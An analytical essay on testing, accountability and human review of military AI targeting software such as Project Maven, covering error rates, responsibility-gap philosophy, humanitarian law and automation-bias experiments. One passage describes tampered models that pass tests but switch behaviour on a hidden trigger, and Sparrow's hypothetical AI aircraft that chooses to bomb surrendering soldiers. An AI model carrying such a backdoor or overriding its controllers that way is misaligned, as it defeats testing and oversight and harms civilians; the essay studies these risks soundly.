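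An aircraft's performance is easier to predict from tests because engineers know the physics. If it flies well at two speeds, they can usually predict how it will fly in between, and they know in advance that its behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound. With machine learning, there is usually no theory to predict where abrupt changes will occur, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and failures may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of concentrated at its edges. Standard test designs estimate performance between tested points, so they tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are.

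Without an explanation, testers mainly lose guidance on which conditions to test. In Li and colleagues' study, the best radar network's high score did not show how much of the attribution went to the background. A tester who knew that a detector relied on gravel would test it in a grassy field, but might otherwise never think to do so. Even a partial finding, such as a large drop in accuracy when researchers blank out the background, shows where to test next.

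The guidebook's own remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, a red team tries to make the system fail, using the result of each test to choose the next. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. If a red team produces 40 failures in 200 attempts, we can't infer a 20% failure rate in ordinary use, because the team deliberately looked for hard cases.

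An enemy, like a red team, looks for ways to make the system fail, but has more at stake. Suppose launcher crews discover that parking under market awnings hides them from the detector. The miss rate could rise from 5% to nearly 100% within a week, and no number of earlier trials could have ruled this out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, also warn of false sensor data and of tampered models that behave normally in tests but change their behavior when a trigger appears. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, though the memo gives no case from a fielded military system. Even 3,000 trials without a failure are no evidence against a hidden trigger that none of them contained.

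A shared model also makes errors cluster. If 20 analysts each have a blind spot, the blind spots will probably differ, so one analyst may catch another's mistake. If every headquarters uses the same detector and it misidentifies a type of crane truck, they will all make that mistake. The average error rate might be the same in both cases, but it gives a commander little idea of how bad the worst day could be.

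Updates also limit what testing can show because, strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version tested. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2025 that the Pentagon could not use hundreds of flight hours in prototypes of the T-7A training aircraft to judge its fitness for operations, because the design had changed so much. Software changes far more quickly. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that early in the war in Ukraine, the American team had its suppliers retrain models overnight. Nobody can run 3,000 new, independent field trials in a night. Engineers can usefully rerun an old set of test pictures to check that the new version hasn't become worse at the old task, but pictures of a desert won't show whether it now works in snow.

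A system's task can change even when its software does not. Maven started as a tool for analysing video, and operators who experimented with it turned it into a targeting tool. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a new legal review. The change should also trigger a new test, because an error rate that is acceptable for counting vehicles in a car park may be far too high for choosing which one to destroy.

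An army could measure the software's accuracy during the war itself, on the right terrain and against the right enemy, but it would have few confirmed answers. Inspectors may never reach a burnt-out truck, or may be unable to identify it, and most of the launchers that the software missed would never be counted. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets, confirms what 50 of them were, and finds that all 50 were correct. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 6% on the error rate, and even that holds only if the 50 are a random sample. If inspectors mostly reached targets in open country, the army has learned little about its strikes in towns. Using similar software to assess the damage also risks circularity, as Maven's trouble with wrecked tanks suggests.

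The army can at least check whether conditions have changed. The guidebook recommends comparing recent inputs with the test data, so that a run of snowy pictures would set off a warning. This requires engineers to store inputs and outputs that no single mission needs, so a good decision record helps with reliability as well as investigations. The comparison can show that the pictures are unfamiliar, but people still have to find out whether the labels are wrong.

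Simulation fills some of the gaps. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and recommends simulations that testers keep checking against physical trials. But a network may react to details of a real scene that nobody thought to simulate. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that any dataset or simulation can capture a battlefield where civilians come and go.

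Some gaps in testing are easier to fix. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an article about targeting software and aid workers, argues that current procedures do not test whether models recognise the red cross, the red crescent and other protected emblems. Aid workers often travel in convoys of armoured vehicles and keep supplies in guarded compounds, so a pattern-matching system could easily confuse them with soldiers. The article proposes a pass-or-fail test in which software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present, and a high score for recognising tanks would not predict whether software passes it.

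### Testing people and software together

Analysts normally review and validate Maven's labels before anyone acts on them, according to CSIS, so the error rate that matters for a strike is that of the analysts and the software working together. Separate scores for the analysts and the software are not enough to calculate that rate.

The best-known comparison scores the software and people separately. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) repeats that Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early testing, against 84% for human analysts, and that its score fell to 30% in snow. The figures come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, which compared the software with soldiers. Suppliers have since retrained the models, so the figures are out of date. Later accounts also tend to omit the number of pictures, which affects how precise the scores are. If each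 score came from 50 pictures, the margin of error would put the software between about 46% and 74% and the soldiers between about 74% and 94%, so the two ranges would meet at 74%. With 1,000 pictures, each score would be accurate to within about three points. The share of tanks correctly identified also doesn't measure how often the software or the soldiers see a tank that isn't there.

Even if both published scores are right and come from the same pictures, they don't determine how well the soldiers would do with the software's help. If the soldiers and the software never fail on the same picture, and the soldiers always side with whichever is correct, together they would score 100%. If the software fails on every picture the soldiers get wrong, the best possible score is 84%, which the soldiers achieve alone. If the soldiers accept the software's answer whenever it is wrong and keep their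 own whenever it is right, the score could be as low as 44%.

Maven's software performed both badly and well in its first deployment, in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. A test of single frames would not have revealed the flickering. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor then helped them adjust how they used it, and during a live raid the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

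A fair trial would give the same pictures and time limit to analysts with the software and analysts without it, then count misses and false alarms in both groups. If analysts alone are wrong 2% of the time and the software halves that rate, each group would need about 2,300 independent decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also considered comparing them with people unfair, because software can search far more territory. That objection has some merit, since a mediocre detector may still be useful where nobody would otherwise look, provided that somebody can check what it finds.

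The extra volume can, however, increase the number of mistakes even when the error rate falls. Suppose that analysts working alone nominate 100 targets a day and get 2% wrong, which makes two mistakes. With software, they nominate 1,000 a day and get 1% wrong, which makes ten. The software would still meet the standard in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, which would require error rates no higher than those of trained operators.

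Speed can hide the same problem in planning. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the AI plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI Writes Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. If each plan takes ten minutes to check, generating it in seconds makes little difference. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues for giving the software narrow jobs, which keeps checking practical because operators have a fair idea of what the right answer should look like. This is sensible, but it works less well the more a system combines sources that no single operator could follow.

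### The error rates that are public

Early reports of Maven's accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its combat trials. Kraus writes that more than half of the detections in the Somalia period were wrong. The two accounts may concern different places or versions, but both could also be true of the same software, because a detector can label most objects correctly and still be wrong in most of its alerts.

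Later evidence is thinner. Whitworth claimed that Maven's models match or exceed people, but gave no numbers that an outsider could check. Manson reports that a model trained on many pictures of ships could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with one camera, a splash of sea spray could make the software lose its target. She also told Bateman that automatic target recognition aboard drones had not succeeded.

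A reliability figure for one system also cannot be used for another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and the same is true of good test results. They note that the reliability of Clearview AI's face-recognition software, which the company offered to Ukraine, remains unclear.

No operational error rate is public for the Maven Smart System, in Iran or anywhere else. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army developed Maven, says that details of the system are not appropriate to publish while it is in operation. The DOT&E report does not list Maven among department-wide or Army programmes. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the defence secretary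 has cut DOT&E's staff by more than half.

Militaries have reason to keep some test results secret, since an enemy who learned that a detector fails in snow would know when to move. The Pentagon may well have good accuracy figures that it does not release. Without them, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether 10 or 200 of the first 1,000 targets in Iran were wrong.

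## Can a commander answer for relying on a recommendation nobody can explain?

Suppose testers tried the system on enough independent vehicles in the right terrain, and nearly all of its nominations were correct. Then it nominates a bread truck, a commander approves the strike, and the driver dies. Nobody can explain why the system scored the truck so high. A superior officer, a court or the driver's family can still ask the commander to justify the decision, and the commander can cite the test results. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that is an adequate answer.

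### The responsibility gap

The idea that learning machines could leave nobody responsible for a harm goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes, because no owner could expect that.

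Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. One example is a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and how difficult each stretch was, then uses them to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover was using what it had learned on Mars. Neither could have predicted or prevented the accident, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias doubts that societies will give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

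This argument fits targeting software less well. The rover learned while it was driving, whereas a detector that engineers retrain and reissue stays the same until somebody installs the next version. Both are opaque, but opacity is a weaker excuse, because a commander who cannot look inside a model can still ask how it did in tests.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it has learned to make choices they could not predict, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander seems a better candidate, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But if the aircraft chooses its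 own targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it does, and punishing the commander for its choice would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are too young to bear responsibility.

Sparrow also argues that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Since nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by the imagined aircraft, Sparrow concludes that using it would be unethical.

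Much of this depends on how independent the machine is. Sparrow's aircraft has something like motives of its own, and Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are closer to artillery. Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But a version of it returns when the human relies heavily on a computer's analysis. Sparrow's example is a fighter pilot whose display marks nearby objects as friend or foe. An officer looking at a yellow box on Maven's screen is in a similar position. Sparrow asks whether we can still blame the pilot if the display is wrong, and does not settle the question. The answer probably depends on whether the pilot had any reason to doubt the display and any way to check it.

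### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this debate runs several problems together. They describe four gaps:

- **Culpability.** Somebody suffers harm, but nobody deserves blame because nobody could predict or control what happened.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own actions to others who ask, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis.
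- **Public accountability.** Officials cannot explain their decisions to a public forum. AI adds to this problem by moving discretion from officials to programmers, data analysts and contractors, whose work the public rarely sees.
- **Active responsibility.** People who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable to fulfil it. Soldiers may know the law perfectly well but use an AI weapon unlawfully because of poor training or pressure from superiors.

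A strike can involve one of these gaps without the others. The commander who approved the strike on the bread truck might deserve no blame and still be unable to say why the truck was on the list. Another commander might explain a strike fully and honestly but deserve blame for having ignored the test results. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a gap can arise without machine learning, since the problem of many hands can produce one in any large bureaucracy.

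Matthias and Sparrow are mostly concerned with culpability, which requires foresight and control, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense requires neither. A defence minister may have to explain to parliament a strike they had never heard of, and could lose office over it. So even if Matthias and Sparrow are right that blame would sometimes be unfair, somebody can still have a duty to explain what happened.

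### Answering for the decision to use the system

An obvious reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people are responsible for choosing to rely on the machine. Although nobody chose the truck's score of 87, people did choose to buy the software, to use it in this district with a cut-off of 70, and to allow seven minutes for review. The risks of those choices were foreseeable, even though the particular error was not. Similarly, a driver who knows that a car's brakes fail once in every fifty stops cannot excuse a crash by saying that nobody could have predicted which stop it would be.

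This reply shows who should answer for the death, but not that they did anything wrong. The driver with bad brakes is reckless because cars with good brakes are easy to find. A commander might have had no better way to find launchers, in which case relying on the system could have been reasonable and nobody would be to blame.

Some philosophers accept that result. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view from Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if it lowers overall risk and keeps each person's risk as low as the technology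 allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, because the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care for AI.

The comparison with bridges is also weak because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas people who live beside the warehouse bear the risk of a foreign army's targeting software and benefit only if that army would otherwise have bombed them less accurately.

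Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would guarantee that a forum had somebody to question, and a general who had signed such a promise would have a strong reason to ask about error rates. Consent also makes punishment less unfair. But signing would not help the general understand why the software made a mistake, so the forum might get little more than an apology.

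Commanders also answer for subordinates whom they cannot fully predict. A colonel cannot read a lieutenant's mind, so relies on the lieutenant's training and record. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that armed forces assign responsibility through command, and that proposals based on direct human control of machines do not match how armed forces work. The comparison with subordinates is only partly helpful, because software cannot bear responsibility. If a lieutenant shells the wrong house, a court can question and convict the lieutenant, and the colonel is responsible too. With software, the commander has to bear all of the responsibility or some of it disappears. Unlike software whose recommendations nobody can explain, the lieutenant can also give a reason that somebody can check, such as having seen a launch tube on the roof.

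Combat dogs may be a closer comparison, because they cannot answer questions either. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that a handler has no access to the dog's mind but knows from long experience when the dog is likely to misbehave, so it is reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Wood proposes that people who use opaque AI should likewise consider themselves its handlers, with clear and traceable responsibility for the results.

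In a 2024 paper, Wood calls for dedicated handlers, each responsible for one system or a small group of them and ideally trained together with it. That is a high standard, and most users of a program as widespread as Maven probably do not meet it. If engineers retrain a model overnight, what an officer has learned about its behavior may no longer hold the next morning.

### Whether good test results are enough

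In a 2024 paper, Wood also argues in detail that soldiers can use AI responsibly without explanations. They need to be able to predict when a system will work and when it won't. Knowing why might help them learn this faster, but they don't have to be engineers to recognise a situation in which a weapon is likely to cause an accident. Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or look for the cause of a fault.

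In combat, explanations could even do harm. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heat maps showing the evidence for labeling a picture of a dog "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked remarkably similar. A soldier in a hurry might take such a map as a good reason to attack. A more detailed explanation could take too long to read. Wood also worries that officials will treat explainability as a box to tick and neglect training.

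In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Wood cites the case as an example of what can happen without good training and teamwork. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and argues that better explanations of how the system worked would not have addressed any of these problems.

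People also rely on human judgement that they cannot explain. Wood can tell apart six ways that the family dog, Buddy, sniffs the ground, and knows which one means that Buddy has found food and needs a leash. But Wood doubts that a stranger could learn this from a description. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it reduces pain, and few patients would have been better off waiting for that discovery.

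The comparison with medicine supports a general policy better than it supports a particular decision. Regulators try to test a drug on people like those who will take it, but a detector may have to work in snow without having been tested in it. Patients usually agree to treatment and expect to benefit from it, unlike the people a strike may harm. A doctor can also stop a drug if the patient develops a rash, but a commander cannot undo a missile strike on a civilian truck.

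Wood's argument depends on more than a high success rate. It assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if they miss more real targets. It also relies on a person who knows the system well enough to recognize when to distrust it. Wood accepts that an explanation is valuable after a mistake, when a court or an investigator would want one. The argument therefore mostly concerns what soldiers need during an operation, and it leaves open what they owe others afterward.

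### Reasons for attacking this target

In comments published with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that people must make the legal judgements, such as whether someone is a lawful target, and that technical indicators can never replace those judgements. Commanders may use software to inform them. But they must consider information from all available sources, and the ICRC thinks that relying solely on one system's output is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation". It wants users to have enough time to think and to be able to understand the output, challenge it and compare it with another source.

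Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could gradually weaken if armed forces replace the judgements the law requires with probabilities. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) note that opaque models sacrifice transparency for performance, and examine whether armies that accept this trade-off still comply with the law.

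A system's success rate applies equally to every target it nominates, so it gives the commander no reason to attack this truck in particular. Matthias makes a related point about lifts. Even if 97% of them perform within 1% of their best, errors can still happen, so Matthias does not consider that figure a useful answer to the question of who is responsible for an error.

The commander also has to decide whether to attack a correctly identified target, even if the detector is never wrong. Wood acknowledges that a system could reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them without accounting for nearby civilians. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that software may correctly identify enemy fighters as lawful targets but miss a moral reason not to attack them.

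But a commander can give reasons for attacking a target without being able to explain the software. Wood and Rebera imagine a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard sees on the video that the person has no weapon and does nothing. The guard doesn't know why the system made the mistake and doesn't need to. An officer could justify a strike in the same way, by pointing to the launch tubes that anyone can see in the picture. That reason is about the truck, so the officer can give it even if nobody can explain why the detector's confidence was 0.81.

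Accountability is harder when people cannot confirm a recommendation by looking at the evidence themselves. The picture may be too blurry to show any tubes. Or the system may score people on their phone records, as Skynet reportedly did, and no analyst could confirm such a score just by looking at the calls. The score may then be the only reason for an attack, and nobody can check it without an explanation. But software is also especially useful in these cases, because it may find targets that people would miss.

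### One strike by a system that is right 98% of the time

Suppose 98% of the system's nominations in realistic trials were real launchers. It nominates the truck beside the warehouse. Before the commander approves the strike, an analyst objects because she has watched video of the ten minutes before the nomination and saw the driver unloading trays of bread.

Somebody who trusts the test results might reply that the system is right 49 times for every time it is wrong. But that is an average over all nominations, and there was probably no bread in most of them. Suppose the analyst would be 100 times as likely to see this with an ordinary truck as with a launcher. Bayes's rule says to multiply the original odds by the strength of the new evidence:

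$$\frac{0.98}{0.02} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{49}{100}$$

The odds that the truck is a launcher are now 49 to 100, so the probability has fallen from 98% to about 33%. If launcher crews often pose as bakers, the bread is weaker evidence. If an analyst were only five times as likely to see bread with an ordinary truck as with a launcher, the chance of a launcher would still be about 91%. The commander may not know which figure is closer to the truth, but cannot answer the objection by repeating "98%".

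The calculation assumes that the system's score did not already reflect the bread. If the score was based on the full ten minutes of video, adding the analyst's evidence could count the same evidence twice. A good decision record would show whether the model received the whole video or just one frame. If it received the whole video, the commander would also want to know whether the unloading had affected the score, but there may be no one who can explain that in time. A cautious commander would wait and get another look at the truck.

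Now suppose nobody objected before the strike, and the driver's brother later asks why the army killed the driver. If the army answers that its system is right 98% of the time, it has explained why it uses the system but not why it attacked this truck. We would expect about 20 in every 1,000 nominations to be wrong, and the army could give the same answer to all 20 families.

The brother could reasonably ask what the officer saw and whether anyone had watched the rest of the video. The army would have a decent answer if the officer had watched it, found nothing suspicious and checked a second source, even though nobody could explain the score. If the officer had approved the strike after three seconds, the test results would not make up for that. This is a realistic worry because there is some evidence that people who review a machine's output tend to defer to it.

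Still, the brother cannot reasonably demand that the army never make a mistake. If analysts working alone would be wrong 5% of the time and the system is wrong 2% of the time, giving up the system could kill more people like the baker, at least if the number of strikes stayed the same. An army that rejected the more accurate system only because nobody could explain it would have to justify those deaths too.

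### What the law expects of commanders

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the rules for attacks under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977, sets out these rules in Articles 51 and 57.

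Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Whether a commander complied therefore depends on what they knew and could have checked, and an honest mistake after careful checks is not a violation. The Protocol does not require software to be explainable or set a success rate above which checking becomes unnecessary. If a second drone was free and there was time to use it, good test results would be a weak justification for not using it to check the target.

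The order of these steps also matters. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* emphasises that commanders must take precautions before and during their assessment of whether civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who goes straight from a high score to a casualty estimate has skipped those precautions. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. A general error rate of 2% might not create enough doubt, but an analyst's sighting of the driver unloading bread probably would.

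Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilistic advice weakens duties that depend heavily on the context of each attack. They think this question has received little attention in the debate on autonomous weapons.

Breaking these rules is not always a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. A commander who sincerely believed that the truck was a launcher did not intend to attack a civilian. Military law can punish some less serious failures. American courts-martial, for example, can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for negligence.

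Command responsibility, a separate doctrine, makes superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a violation, and did not take all feasible steps to stop it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who knew or "should have known" about crimes by their forces. In the Bemba case in 2009, the court's judges interpreted "should have known" as imposing a duty to seek out information.

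This difference could matter if a commander never asks how often the AI detector mistakes crane trucks for launchers. Under the Protocol's wording, the commander could argue that there was no information to ignore, but judges applying the Rome Statute could ask why the commander hadn't tried to get any.

Neither version works well when the mistake starts with software. Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a violation or crime, and a program is not legally a subordinate. If the operator honestly believed the nomination was correct, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that for autonomous systems, the doctrine "deepens rather than resolves" the lack of accountability. The doctrine might still apply if operators kept approving strikes on crane trucks after several reports that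 the detector confused them with launchers, because it would then be much harder to argue that the operators honestly believed the nominations.

Britain, France, Germany and Australia are parties to both the Protocol and the Rome Statute, but the United States and Israel are parties to neither. The American and Israeli governments broadly accept the duties to distinguish, to avoid excessive harm and to take precautions as customary law, which binds states because of their general practice, but they dispute some of the details. The International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states for crimes on its members' territory, and both governments reject that claim. Two officers from allied countries who approve the same nomination could therefore answer to different courts.

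### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is at fault. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, as the conduct of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* applies this rule to autonomous systems and concludes that it does not matter which person or program carried out the attack. The articles are not a treaty, but Article 4 reflects customary law, which binds the United States and Israel whether or not they sign a treaty.

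The rule settles who acted, but a claimant must still prove that the state broke an obligation. If everyone took feasible precautions before attacking the bread truck, the strike may have been lawful, and the state might owe the family nothing. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts" for autonomous weapons, which would hold the state liable rather than an individual. Such a system could compensate the family without a criminal trial.

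A government might compensate the family without explaining what happened, even to its own parliament. According to the paper, a state could collect all the evidence that international law calls for and disclose none of it at home.

### Weapons reviews

Governments can also check a system before they use it. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but the Pentagon's own rules have required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

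Autonomous weapons clearly need a review, according to Blanchard and Bruun, but it is less clear whether decision-support systems do. The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon is a "means" of warfare, and that software influencing how forces use their weapons is a "method". Under that interpretation, a program like Maven would need a review. A narrower one would require a review of missiles but perhaps not of the software that proposed a thousand targets for them, which seems hard to defend.

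Wood and colleagues suggest distinguishing between systems that advise, those that recommend and those that execute. Reviewers could then be stricter with software that nominates targets than with software that only labels pictures. States have not agreed on such a scheme. A group of lawyers is drafting a manual on the law of AI in warfare. The project runs until 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's profile of Jonathan Kwik, one of the drafters.

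Reviewers would mainly need evidence of reliability, since they assess the system before any strike. A favourable review could help a commander show that it was reasonable to trust the system in general, but it would contain no evidence about the bread truck. Article 36 also does not require states to publish their reviews, so parliament and the driver's family might never see the one for this system.

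### Blame, permission and the duty to explain

The responsibility gap is real, but it is probably narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. It covers cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the system made a mistake nobody could have caught. If nobody tested the detector in snow, or the commander ignored the analyst, somebody is to blame. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because careful and careless officers can both say they trusted the system. A record of what each officer saw and checked would help a court more than an explanation of the score.

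Good test results can justify allowing a system's use, as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use and somebody can overrule the system. An explanation seems unnecessary if people can check each target themselves. If the score is the only evidence, permission is much harder to defend. The law does not explicitly forbid a strike based on the score alone, but such a strike would be difficult to reconcile with the ICRC's position. Wood's argument offers little support for it either, since a handler needs some way to notice that the system is about to go wrong.

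A commander who had permission to use the system and deserves no blame still owes an account of the strike. The commander can describe what the system recommended, what its known weaknesses were, what else the staff checked and why that seemed enough. None of this requires anyone to explain the model. If the forum asks why the truck scored 87, the commander can only say that nobody knows, and the forum may decide that the commander should not have relied on the score. The commander is in a much worse position if the staff checked nothing else.

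## Does human review catch the system's errors?

Governments usually answer questions about AI targeting by saying that a human decides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. CSET quotes a similar promise from Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign in Iran.

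Statements that a human reviews the system's output do not show that the human notices when the software is wrong. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". An officer who approves almost every target the system nominates would probably also approve a strike on a bread truck it had misidentified.

### How often people follow wrong advice

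Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. In targeting, automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve a strike on a baker whom the system has misidentified as a combatant, and algorithm aversion can lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct warning that a truck is civilian.

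The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight pictures in succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told the participants that its opinions were random.

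The 135 people in the laboratory changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and the 423 people in an online version did so in 67.3%. Accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real target identification. It was a memory test, the participants were not soldiers, and they never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, which would make deferring to it sensible, but they had no evidence for that rating. People who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (about 66 out of 100) than those who deferred to the robot (about 49).

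In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then made a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. The estimated chance that someone would switch after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Slight familiarity with AI may therefore make people worse at reviewing its advice than no familiarity.

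That curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it isn't an error rate. The participants could also hardly tell the aircraft apart, so they had little reason to resist advice. In practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, where guessing would give 2.5.

Soldiers may catch more of an AI's errors than civilians do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers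 in 8.5% of cases when it had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both conditions.

Kahn and colleagues suspect West Point's training explains the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets started out much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for this, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and by then far more people had used AI.

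The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that aversion is the bigger problem. I would be cautious about using that number to set policy.

The 516 cadet trials are about as many as we would expect if they included all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Some of the "rejections" may therefore come from cadets who already had the right answer and saw no reason to change it.

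People can also follow a machine's wrong advice when the correct answer is in plain view. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified pictures by their mix of dark and light cells. On one type of picture, where the simulated AI gave wrong advice, people with the AI made errors 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people without it. Warning participants about AI errors lowered the error rate only to 32%, but in a second phase the warned group made errors on 15% of such pictures, compared with 24% for the unwarned group.

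People seem more resistant to moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice their own deference, and few would admit to it. An officer might also reject a machine's advice on how many civilian deaths are acceptable and still accept its identification of a truck as a launcher.

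### Why a better system can be harder to check

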